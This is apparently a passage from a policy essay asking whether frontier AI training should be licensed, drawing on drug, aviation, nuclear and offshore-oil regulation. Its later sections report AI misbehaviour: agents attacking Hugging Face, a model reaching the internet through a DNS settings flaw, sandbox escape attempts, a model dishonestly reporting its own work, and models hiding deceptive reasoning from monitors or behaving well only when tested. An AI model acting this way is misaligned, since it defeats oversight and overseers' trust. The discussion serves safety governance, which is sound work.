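If fear of accidents keeps reactors from being built and coal plants run instead, more people die, but an office that counts only reactor accidents would miss those deaths. Our World in Data estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, and nuclear power about 0.03, including the deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year. At those rates, replacing one reactor with coal would cause about 200 more deaths a year, though fewer if the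 coal plant had modern filters.

Both parties in Washington eventually decided that the process was too slow. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to review applications more efficiently (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors*, 2026). In May 2025 President Trump ordered fixed deadlines, including 18 months for applications to build and operate a new reactor (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2025). A year later the NRC had finished 5 of 27 planned rules. It also loosened its procedure for the mandatory hearings before some licences (*Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process*, 2026).

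The most important of the new rules, Part 53, became final in March 2026. The NRC acknowledges that the previous rules assumed a reactor cooled by ordinary water, so companies with other designs had to ask for exemptions from requirements that made no sense for them. Part 53 relies less on detailed design rules. According to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*, applicants must instead present "a defensible safety case" and keep their risk analysis up to date for the life of the plant. American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* reports that reviews are expected to take 18 months or less and that applications may cost half as much. It also cites a 2023 draft NRC analysis, which estimated that industry and the agency would save $53.6 million to $68.2 million for a single applicant. Nobody can yet tell whether faster review will affect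 safety, because serious reactor accidents are too rare for a year or two of records to show a change.

Part 50 is a warning for anyone writing rules for AI, because a new kind of model can appear within months of the last. But a nuclear regulator has advantages that an AI regulator lacks. Engineers know that a reactor core melts if it loses cooling, and they can trace the pump and valve failures that would cause that. A reactor also stays where its owner built it, while a thief can copy a model's weights and run them in another country.

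### Medicines

Until 1962, an American company could sell a new drug if it gave the FDA evidence of safety and the agency did not object within a set time. That year's amendments required the company to wait for approval and to prove with "adequate and well-controlled" studies that the drug worked. This moved the burden of proof in the way the office proposes for Ardley. The FDA must approve a drug unless it finds one of the grounds for refusal listed in the law. One of those grounds is a lack of substantial evidence that the drug works, so the agency's scientists still have to use their judgement.

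Congress changed the law after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children around the world. Very few were American, because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had used the old law to keep the drug off the market while she repeatedly asked the company for better evidence of safety. The case is therefore good evidence for letting officials refuse an unsafe drug, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether companies should also have to prove that a drug works.

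The evidence for the second requirement is better. When the FDA applied it to drugs already on sale, it found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Patients had been paying for these drugs and taking them in place of something that might have helped.

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known argument against the 1962 law in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). The annual number of new drugs fell from about 40 before the law to about 16 after it. He found no sign that the law had kept out mainly ineffective drugs, and concluded that patients had lost more than they gained.

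The number of new drugs fell in other countries too, so the law cannot explain the whole decline in the United States. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) found that the number of new drugs relative to research spending fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, against about threefold in Britain. That suggests the American rules did reduce innovation, but by much less than comparing American figures before and after the law would imply. Wouters, McKee and Luyten (2020) put the median cost of developing a drug at $985 million, including the cost of failures.

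Delays in approving drugs have certainly killed people, though it is hard to say how many. The pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug available in Britain, could have saved 10,000 American lives a year. But doctors then found that practolol damaged some patients' eyes and abdomens, and its maker withdrew it from general use. A longer British review might have prevented those injuries, even though the wait for approval in America may have led to more deaths from heart disease.

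A 1992 reform allows a cleaner comparison because it sped up review without changing what companies had to prove. Drug companies began to pay fees, and the FDA used the money to hire reviewers and meet deadlines. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster access saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Even on their most pessimistic assumptions, the approval of unsafe drugs led to the loss of about 56,000 years of life. Some of the harm that critics attribute to a strict standard may therefore come from having too few reviewers to apply it.

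*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) recommends the FDA's sequence as a model for AI because officials follow a drug from laboratory work through human trials and after approval. The sequence is safe because exposure grows slowly. A few dozen volunteers take the drug first, then hundreds, then thousands, and a bad result at any of these stages hurts only people who agreed to take part. A developer can also test many things about an AI model in stages, but it cannot run a small trial of the model being stolen or escaping onto the internet.

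### Aircraft

An airliner needs two main approvals from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Mark and Scher explain that a type certificate covers the design, and a production certificate allows the manufacturer to build copies of it. To get a type certificate, the manufacturer must show through analysis, ground tests and flight tests that the design meets published standards. A failure that would destroy the aircraft must be extremely improbable, which engineers usually take to mean less than one chance in a billion per flight hour. The FAA must issue the certificate if the design meets the standards.

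Flying has become much safer. *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (Barnett and Reig Torra, 2024) estimates that, worldwide, one passenger died for every 350,000 who boarded a flight in 1968–1977, and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Certification contributed to this improvement, as did better engines, radar and pilot training. Airlines also learn from accidents because investigators recover flight recorders and publish what went wrong.

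Certifying a new type of airliner generally takes five to nine years. Certifying changes to an approved one takes less time, which gives manufacturers a reason to keep adapting old designs. The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017 as an update of an aircraft first certified in 1967. The MAX's new engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. The software relied on a single sensor at a time. When that sensor failed on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the pilots could not regain control, and 346 people died.

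The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of every design, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check on its behalf. At Boeing, a few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 such employees. Delegation makes sense because the people who designed a system usually understand it best, and aircraft became safer during decades in which the FAA relied on delegation. But these employees depend on the company for their pay and promotion. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure, according to the final report of the U.S. House transportation committee (2020).

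The committee also found that Boeing kept important information from the FAA. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond to a mistaken activation of MCAS within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds and called the result catastrophic. Some of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test and did not report it. The FAA also made a serious mistake. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix there could be as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

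Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months, and the crashes cost Boeing roughly $20 billion. In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over which company employees may act on the agency's behalf and made it illegal to put undue pressure on those employees.

Most experts on frontier models already work at the companies, so an AI regulator would be under even more pressure to delegate. It would also lack some of the FAA's ways to correct a mistake. The FAA could ground every MAX because it knew where each one was, but nobody could recall a model whose weights were already public. Test pilots can also check in advance how an aircraft behaves within known limits of speed, weight and altitude, while users may ask a general-purpose model to do almost anything.

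### Offshore oil and the safety case

On the evening of 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, started a pump whose safety valve the day shift had removed for maintenance. The paperwork that should have warned them had not reached the control room. Gas leaked and exploded. The platform's walls could resist fire but not a blast, and neighbouring platforms went on pumping oil and gas towards it while it burned. The disaster killed 167 people.

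Government inspectors had visited a few weeks earlier. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, called their inspections "superficial to the point of being of little use". The rules were also part of the problem, because they prescribed particular equipment, and an operator could comply with all of them without asking how a leak in one part of the platform might destroy the rest.

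Cullen's 1990 report made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. The government moved responsibility for offshore safety from the energy department, which also promoted oil production, to HSE. Under regulations that came into force in 1993, an operator had to write a safety case for each installation and could not operate without HSE's acceptance. The safety case had to identify everything that could cause a major accident, show how the operator would keep the risks as low as reasonably practicable, and describe how managers would make sure people followed the plan.

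Britain had already used this approach in two other industries. It began to license civil nuclear sites after a fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957, and its inspectors came to expect a written argument that a plant was safe. In 1974 an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough killed 28 people, and from 1984 large chemical sites had to submit safety reports. Cullen extended the approach to platforms, where the operator knew far more than any inspector about how the equipment worked together.

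HSE judges each operator's argument, because the regulations set no fixed list of requirements that guarantees acceptance. An operator can appeal to a minister if HSE rejects its argument. This gives officials more discretion than a boiler inspector had, and it also leaves engineers free to control a hazard in a new way if they can show that it works.

No fire or explosion on a British platform has since killed nearly as many people, though two workers died in a gas release on the Brent Bravo platform in 2003. Disasters on that scale were rare before 1988 too, so their absence proves little. A comparison with the United States, which relied mainly on detailed rules in the 2000s, gives some support to the European approach. The U.S. commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster reported in 2011 that offshore workers were more than four times as likely to die per hour worked in American waters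 as in European waters between 2004 and 2009. Many of the same companies worked in both places, but differences in weather, equipment and reporting may explain part of the gap. The industry estimated that British operators had already spent about £1 billion on safety improvements before Cullen reported.

A safety case can also become a paper exercise. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the contractors who prepared its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because it had flown for decades. They missed a hot pipe next to a place where fuel could collect.

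The operator of an oil platform can list the main hazards that could kill people on it, because people have been handling oil and gas for more than a century. Frontier AI developers start with a much shorter list of known hazards, and it is unclear whether they can write a convincing safety case.

### What the successes have in common

| Industry | What the applicant shows | Who decides | Is a qualified applicant owed permission? | What happened | Where AI differs |
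|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US steamboats, from 1852 | The boiler holds 1.5 times its working pressure; engineers are competent | Federal inspectors | Yes, with reasons for refusal and an appeal | Deaths per mile fell about 70%, partly from better technology | No single strength to measure; tests can cause harm |
| US nuclear power | A safe design; technical and financial qualification | NRC | Partly; the NRC's opinion of the danger counts | No proven public deaths from radiation; building costs rose steeply | Weights can be copied and moved |
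| US medicines, from 1962 | The drug is safe and works | FDA | Yes, unless a listed ground for refusal applies | Ineffective drugs left the market; fewer new drugs and some deadly delays | No small trial of theft or escape |
| US aircraft | The design meets published standards | FAA, partly through company staff | Yes | Far fewer deaths per flight; 346 died on the 737 MAX | Open-ended uses; no way to ground public weights |
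| UK offshore oil, from 1993 | The operator has found and controlled major hazards | HSE | No fixed list to meet; refusal can be appealed | No second Piper Alpha; high initial cost | Fewer known hazards |

Where licensing clearly helped, people already knew how the product failed, and inspectors had a test for that failure and the knowledge and access to carry it out. The steamboat laws come closest to an experiment. Congress tried licensing without a test in 1838 and with one in 1852, and only the second law had a measurable effect. The 737 MAX shows that a good test is not enough. A test pilot had found the danger in a simulator six years before the first crash, but the result did not reach the regulator.

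The security of model weights has the first two of these features. Thieves get into computers through stolen passwords, unpatched software and dishonest employees, and professional testers can attempt the same break-ins and report how far they got. The third feature depends on whether the state can hire such testers and give them access to a company's servers. A licence based on security would resemble the 1852 steamboat law, except that it would have to protect against opponents who keep looking for new ways to break in.

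For loss of control, AI has part of the first feature. Since the attack on Hugging Face, developers know of one way it can happen and can try to provoke the same behaviour under tighter security. But passing such a test is weaker evidence than a boiler's passing at 165 pounds, because nobody knows how closely a model's behaviour in the test predicts its behaviour elsewhere. Access is also incomplete. METR investigated the attack, but as a private organisation it lacked the powers steamboat inspectors had in 1852 to summon witnesses to testify under oath and to suspend licences.

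None of the three features is in place for an AI disaster that kills millions. No test has a record of predicting such a disaster, and an inspector with full access would not know what result to look for. A licence aimed at that danger would be closer to the law of 1838, because inspectors would certify a model as "sound" with no agreed way to find out whether it was. A more useful first step may be to fund research into how such a disaster could happen. The government did this for boilers when it paid for the Franklin Institute's experiments on why they burst, long before it required owners to prove their boilers safe.

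## Whether an AI developer can prove it is safe enough

Suppose Ardley stops arguing about its rights and tries to give the office the proof it wants. A security audit could answer most of the question about theft. Control is harder to prove, and larger developers have spent much of 2026 trying to do so for their own models.

### What a developer can put forward

A capability test sets a model tasks, such as breaking into a practice network, to find out what it could do if it tried. The result helps a developer most when the model fails, because a model that cannot break into computers needs few safeguards against doing so. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) bases the company's internal rules on such tests. A model rated "High" could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model rated "Critical" could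 create new ways of causing severe harm, and needs safeguards while OpenAI is still developing it. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber capabilities, so it can no longer argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous in that field and has to show that its safeguards work.

Developers test safeguards by attacking them, a practice called red-teaming. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI strengthened the sandboxes (sealed computing environments) in which it trains models and had testers attack them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company also aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and that staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they had to pause the activity. By November, OpenAI could cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop,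 according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. An inspector could measure how long the alerts, pauses and cutoffs take.

But red-teaming tests safeguards only against attacks that somebody thought of. On 20 September, about a month after OpenAI described its stronger sandboxes, a model in training used a mistake in the settings of the internet's address system to get limited internet access.

Outside evaluators can look for what a developer missed. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four of them: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes the terms. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, with access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring records. They will test whether training gave models a reason to work against their developer, whether strong tests can provoke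 such behaviour, whether it has already happened in internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish its conclusions. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

Zvi considers the evaluators credible but points out that these agreements give them less access than employees have, although Altman had promised them the same access. Anthropic has also promised employee-level access, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's first evaluator, Accenture, already runs a joint business group with the company.

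Companies also publish safety frameworks, which set out what they will do if tests find danger. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the early frameworks of three companies all included conditions for halting development. But these frameworks are promises that the company can usually change. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders may reject an internal safety group's advice on safeguards, subject to oversight by a board committee. Anthropic's current policy relies on reports about the risks of its models every three to six months. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can rewrite it at any time.

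### One safety case, step by step

Ardley could give the office test results and policies, but the office would still have to work out whether they showed that the system was safe. A safety case is meant to supply the argument that they do. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, apply the term to deploying a system in a given context, while *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends it to development and takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. Engineers can estimate the risk, but the people exposed to it and their government should decide how much is acceptable.

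On 28 September 2026 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which gives guidelines for making this argument about reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and automated graders reward good results. OpenAI thinks developers should have to document safety before starting or continuing any such frontier run. The fullest accounts of the steps are 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. If Ardley followed the guidelines, it would do the following.

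1. Review the training tasks. Staff and AI agents look for faulty tasks that a model could pass by cheating, and repair them so that training does not reward it.
2. Measure behaviour. The company tests the model for unwanted actions, tracks whether it recognises that it is in a test, and sets a limit beyond which the run may not go ahead.
3. Contain the model. Testers attack the sandbox using partly trained versions of the same model, and the company keeps records of what its agents do in a form that nobody can alter.
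4. Monitor the run. If nobody answers a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.
5. Invite dissent. A colleague from outside the training team writes a report attacking the argument and giving a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond.
6. Seek approval. The reviewers include a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
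7. Prepare to stop. Auditors get enough access to check the argument, and the company plans in advance how to pause every affected run if a new flaw undermines it.
8. Investigate failures. After a serious incident the company looks for the cause in the training, warns outsiders who were affected and publishes its conclusions.

The fifth step guards against the assumption of safety that undermined the Nimrod's safety case. The third and fourth steps produce evidence an inspector could check without trusting the model. The second step is the least reliable because it depends on the model behaving in a test as it would elsewhere.

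OpenAI's process differs most from the offshore one at the sixth step, because OpenAI's own executives decide whether to accept the company's argument, whereas HSE decides whether to accept an oil company's. The Indian Express adds that the guidelines do not cover a model's release or its use inside the company. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks the steps would be a great improvement if OpenAI carried them all out, but doubts they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He also wants the company to count an attempt to break the rules as an incident even if the safeguards stop it.

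OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November, has since extended safety reviews from training to internal use and release. On 30 November the company proposed that all developers should have to show that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to cross a new capability threshold. Its *People must remain in control of the future* suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10. If that probability rises to 1/8, the perplexity falls to 8.

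Perplexity is a poor trigger for a legal duty, although it is conveniently a single number, because the result depends on which text the developer chooses and how its model divides text into pieces. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A perplexity threshold could therefore miss a model like o1-mini, and a threshold based on computing power probably would too. OpenAI has published its figures, but outsiders cannot verify them. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the thresholds.

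### Why good results may mislead

An AI model that recognises a safety test could behave well until the test is over. This is rarely a problem in a driving test, because few bad drivers can drive well for half an hour just by wanting to. It may matter more for an AI model, because the office wants to know what the model will choose to do as well as what it can do. OpenAI treats this problem as a possible reason to block a training run. The attack on Hugging Face, apparently an attempt to learn how a test was scored, suggests that agents pay attention to how people test them.

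Developers can sometimes detect such a plan because many models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors can check this text for signs of deception. But if graders penalize a model for what it writes there, training may teach it to omit deceptive reasoning and still act on it. OpenAI's guidelines therefore hide the reasoning from automated graders. Monitoring may still not remain effective, since OpenAI said in November that its models had become harder to monitor as they grew more capable. It wants the first of its proposed thresholds to focus on this problem.

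Capability tests are also running out of difficult tasks. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. If two models complete every task in a test, the test cannot show which is more capable. A developer may therefore be unable to prove that a model falls below the level of danger set by a safety requirement.

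Tests can miss a problem even when a model is not hiding anything. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that staff used for long tasks and that failed in ways existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and then restored limited access. This is a sensible way to improve tests, but it works only after the model has failed in use.

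In most cases, the company that gains from passing a safety test also chooses the test and marks the results. David Robinson, who oversaw OpenAI's safety reports for 12 launches, resigned in 2026 and wrote that current tests cannot guarantee safe behaviour after release. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports that he wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. It also reports Anthropic's disclosure that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of test runs. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this figure, but an inspector would need to know how closely the tests resembled ordinary work before deciding whether it shows a problem with the model, the sandbox or neither.

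### How many dangerous models would pass

Suppose an office checks 1,000 models, 50 of them dangerous, with a test that catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly refuses 10% of the safe ones. Now suppose some dangerous models learn to recognise the test, so that it catches only half of them.

| | Test works as designed | Some models recognise the test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models refused | 45 | 25 |
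| Safe models refused | 95 | 95 |
| All models refused | 140 | 120 |
| Dangerous models passed | 5 | 25 |
| All models passed | 860 | 880 |
| Dangerous share of models passed | 0.6% | 2.8% |

As in the example about parents, most refusals are mistakes, with about two safe models refused for every dangerous one. The good test still helps the public, since it cuts the share of dangerous models from 5% of all models to 0.6% of those that pass.

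When models detect that they are being tested, five times as many dangerous ones get through. Refusals fall only from 140 to 120, so the office might not notice its mistake until one of the 25 dangerous models it approved causes harm.

A second test with the same error rates would help a lot if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Of the five dangerous models that passed the good test, it would pass only 0.5 on average, though it would also refuse about 85 more safe models. But the mistakes may well not be independent, because a model that can detect one test may well detect another. It is therefore better to combine a behavioural test with a different kind of evidence, such as an attack on the sandbox by human experts.

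A real office would not know any of the numbers in the table. To measure how many dangerous models a test catches, it would need models it already knew were dangerous. Researchers can deliberately train models to misbehave, but these may be easier to catch than one that developed the tendency by accident. No one knows what share of future models will be dangerous, either. Carpenter (2024) argues that a simple copy of the FDA's system would fit frontier AI badly, partly because of this kind of uncertainty and partly because the product is hard to define.

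### What the pauses prove

Developers have stronger evidence to offer when a test delays their own work. In August OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it tried smaller ones and checked its safeguards. After the escape of 20 September, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. InfoCom reports that Anthropic says its decision was unrelated to any incident.

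OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September. Zvi quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s interview with Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, who said the model was worse than its predecessor at being honest with users about what it had and had not done, and at asking permission before continuing with tasks. When it continued without permission, it sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

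This is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can distinguish a worse model from a better one and that a bad result can stop a product. A sceptic may answer that a dishonest assistant would also have sold badly, and Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business. A more serious limit is that the tests caught a model that deceived people clumsily, so they give the office little evidence about a model that deceives people well.

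The pauses are harder to interpret. They show that managers will give up time and money for safety, which Ardley's managers have yet to show. But two of the pauses followed failures of earlier safeguards, and in each case the company decided for itself when it was safe to resume. OpenAI complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals apply comparable standards. A company in that position may resume too soon.

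Independent checks sometimes support the developer. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that METR questioned the method of a risk report but affirmed that the risk was low. METR's judgement counts for more than the company's word, because METR was willing to criticise the report. But the judgement is about existing models, so an office would have less reason to accept it for Ardley's model, which may be able to do things that no earlier model could.

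### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against licensing

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the state should not demand this kind of proof through a licence. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (June 2023), they argued that malicious developers would ignore the law. The state could try to catch them by making data centres report customers who use a lot of computing power. But the cost of reaching any given level of capability keeps falling, so ever smaller users would have to be monitored, in every country. They point out that training an image-recognition program to the same quality became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $23 million in seven years.

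Narayanan and Kapoor accept that licensing only the most powerful models might be more practical, but think it would help for a few years at most and would leave a handful of companies in control of those models. A security flaw in one widely used model would affect thousands of products, and a job applicant rejected by one employer's software might find that every employer used the same software. The companies could influence what millions of people read and think, and could dismiss their critics as outsiders who did not understand the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather have a diverse group of academics, companies and charities develop and evaluate the best models.

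A licence could deter honest small companies and still fail to stop dishonest ones. This weakens the objection that the two halves of the argument conflict because a licence that anyone can evade will not protect the incumbents from competition.

A better reply is that a licence binding only large companies like OpenAI and Anthropic would still have covered the worst known accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor were answering people who wanted to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands, but in 2026 OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's own models broke into three organisations. Both companies are easy to find and unlikely to ignore a law.

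Falling costs also matter less at the frontier, where companies spend the savings on more powerful models. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American companies to supervise. A delay of a few years may be worthwhile if developers use the time to learn how to contain a dangerous model before cheap copies of it spread.

That last argument depends on someone using the time well, and it implies that a licence will eventually stop working for any particular capability. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer*, which favours more oversight, also calls licensing insufficient, especially if it covers only the largest efforts. The worry about concentration has grown stronger since 2023. Zvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own safety standards body by early 2027. If a legislature made that body's standards the test for a licence, three of the leading companies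 would have written the test for their competitors.

### When nobody can pass

Suppose the office agrees that Ardley's safety case is as good as any in the industry, but refuses permission because nobody can yet prove that a new model will stay under control. The office has then banned a kind of training run, whatever it calls the rule.

American law does not forbid such conditions outright. In 1976 California barred approval of new nuclear power plants until its energy commission could find that there was a proven way to dispose of high-level nuclear waste, approved by the responsible federal agency. No electricity company could meet that condition by designing a better plant. Two companies sued, and the Supreme Court upheld the halt in *PG&E v. State Energy Resources Commission* (1983). Four decades later, the United States still had no permanent repository for the waste from its power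 plants.

The Court decided the case on economic grounds. Congress had reserved nuclear safety regulation for the federal government and left states to decide whether they needed a power plant and could afford it. The Court accepted California's explanation that, without a way to dispose of the waste, plants might have to shut down and electricity could become unpredictably expensive. It said a state halt based on safety would have been invalid, though two justices disagreed on that point.

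So *PG&E* is of limited help to the office. It shows that a legislature can make an industry wait for something the industry does not control, but the dispute was about whether federal law had displaced the state's, so the case does not establish that such a condition is fair to someone with a right to go ahead. California's condition was a decision about whether the state should have more nuclear power at all, and it would be hard to defend as a test of competence under *Dent*, which calls for requirements that applicants can attain.

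Florida's attorney general has asked for a similar condition on AI. He wants a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties have approved its guardrails, Zvi reports. Whether OpenAI could satisfy such an order would depend on whether a competent third party was willing to approve any guardrails, and on the standard it used.

A ban can still be legitimate. If a training run had a substantial chance of killing millions of people and no company could make it safe, that would be a reason to forbid it. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, than build it in a way that gave up human control. But a state that imposes a ban has to justify the loss of the technology's benefits to everyone who would have used it, and the fact that applicants failed a test is not enough to justify that loss.

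The office could avoid a ban by asking for proof in stages. Before the run, Ardley would have to show that outside experts using the most capable models available had tried and failed to break out of its sandbox, that its staff could stop the run within a minute, and that it had answered a written dissent. It would then train the model part of the way, pause, and repeat the test with the partly trained model. A competent company could meet each of these conditions. The model might still find a way out that nobody had imagined, and the office would have to decide openly whether that risk was small enough to accept.

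## Research and training before anything is released

Ardley could also object that the office is intervening too early, because nobody outside the company will use the model during the training run. Lawmakers often regulate work at this stage less strictly. A chemist may make and study a compound that no pharmacy may sell, and most of the EU's AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market. If research has special protection, the state might have to wait until Ardley wants to release something.

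### Why research has a freedom of its own

The philosopher Torsten Wilholt examined two arguments for freedom of research in *Scientific Freedom* (2010). The first is that a society learns more when many researchers follow their own judgement than when one authority directs them, because nobody can tell in advance which line of research will succeed. The second is that citizens need facts to judge their government, so the government should not control how people find them.

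Both arguments support a university team that studies AI models and publishes its results more strongly than they support Ardley. Ardley plans to keep its training methods secret, so other researchers could not build on them. The political argument is a good reason to stop officials from blocking a study of errors in the government's own AI systems, but it gives less support to a company building a product. Still, part of what Ardley would learn clearly counts as science, because nobody knows exactly what a model can do until somebody trains it.

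International law recognises freedom of research in general terms. Article 15(3) of the UN's International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights obliges states to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research and creative activity". Article 4 lets states limit this freedom by law to promote the general welfare in a democratic society. The United States signed the covenant in 1977 but has never ratified it.

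Under Article 13 of the EU Charter, scientific research "shall be free of constraint", though Article 52 allows proportionate limits, as it does for the freedom to conduct a business. Article 13 also protects private institutions. In *Commission v Hungary* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice found that Hungary had violated Article 13 with a law that forced the private Central European University to move most of its teaching to Vienna.

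Germany's constitution protects research without listing any exceptions, yet in 2010 its Constitutional Court upheld strict rules on genetically modified crops, including a public register of the fields where they grow. The court reasoned that scientists had not settled the long-term effects, so the legislature had a special duty of care. In Europe, Ardley could therefore claim a right to research as well as its right to do business, but a court would weigh both against the danger to other people.

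### A right to research in American law

The US Constitution does not mention research, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether there is a constitutional right to do it. John Robertson, a law professor, argued for one in *The Scientists' Right to Research* (1978). He reasoned that if the First Amendment protects a scientist who reports a finding, it must also protect the work that produces the finding. In his view, the state would need a very strong reason to forbid a subject of study, but it could regulate methods that endanger other people.

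Barry McDonald, also a law professor, took the narrower view in 2005 that the First Amendment protected scientific expression but gave no right to research as such. On his view, a court could still review a limit on research that interfered, even indirectly, with the flow of scientific information. This gives much more protection to scientists who publish than to companies that keep their results to themselves.

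Weinstein (2009), in *Democracy, individual rights and the regulation of science*, argues that judges should ask whether a restriction really affects a fundamental individual right or mainly concerns the general welfare. He thinks elected bodies and their delegates should decide questions of general welfare. He and Robertson disagree largely about whether to trust legislatures or judges. A legislature may panic about an unfamiliar science, and the patients whom a discovery would save cannot vote for it in advance. But a judge has no better way than a legislator to compare a future cure with a future epidemic, and voters cannot remove a federal judge who gets it wrong.

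Even Robertson would probably accept a rule that Ardley must guard its model weights, as a limit on how research is done, so the choice between these views matters little for that rule. It matters more for a ban on training large models.

In *Constitutional Constraints on Regulation*, part of a 1981 report on genetics, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment wrote that scientists may think, speak and write almost without restraint, but that experiments are actions, which the state may regulate more the more they affect people or the environment. The office expected courts to require compelling reasons and the least drastic means for limits on research, so a temporary rule would be easier to defend than a permanent ban. Laws about the resulting products would need only a rational basis.

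The office also distinguished the physical dangers of doing an experiment from objections to what it might reveal. Protecting health is a good reason to regulate an experiment, but the belief that people should not know certain things is not, even if the knowledge would upset their ideas about human nature. The office was unsure about knowledge that would let someone change the human species, because no court had considered anything like it.

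In practice, restricting a research method can amount to banning the knowledge it would produce. Biologists who must work with a virus in a sealed laboratory can still learn what they wanted to know, though at greater expense. But if the state forbids the only experiment that could answer a question, nobody learns the answer. Some bills would halt all large training runs, which would have this effect because researchers cannot be sure that what they see in a small model will hold in a large one. The state would have a better motive than a censor, but a court should still weigh the lost knowledge against the halt, especially when some of that knowledge concerns safety.

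### The pause on recombinant DNA

Biologists faced a similar choice in the early 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Some feared that a common gut bacterium might acquire a gene from a cancer virus and spread among people. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments. Scientists apparently complied, though no law required them to.

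In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most work on recombinant DNA could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. Riskier experiments would require better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few experiments would have to wait.

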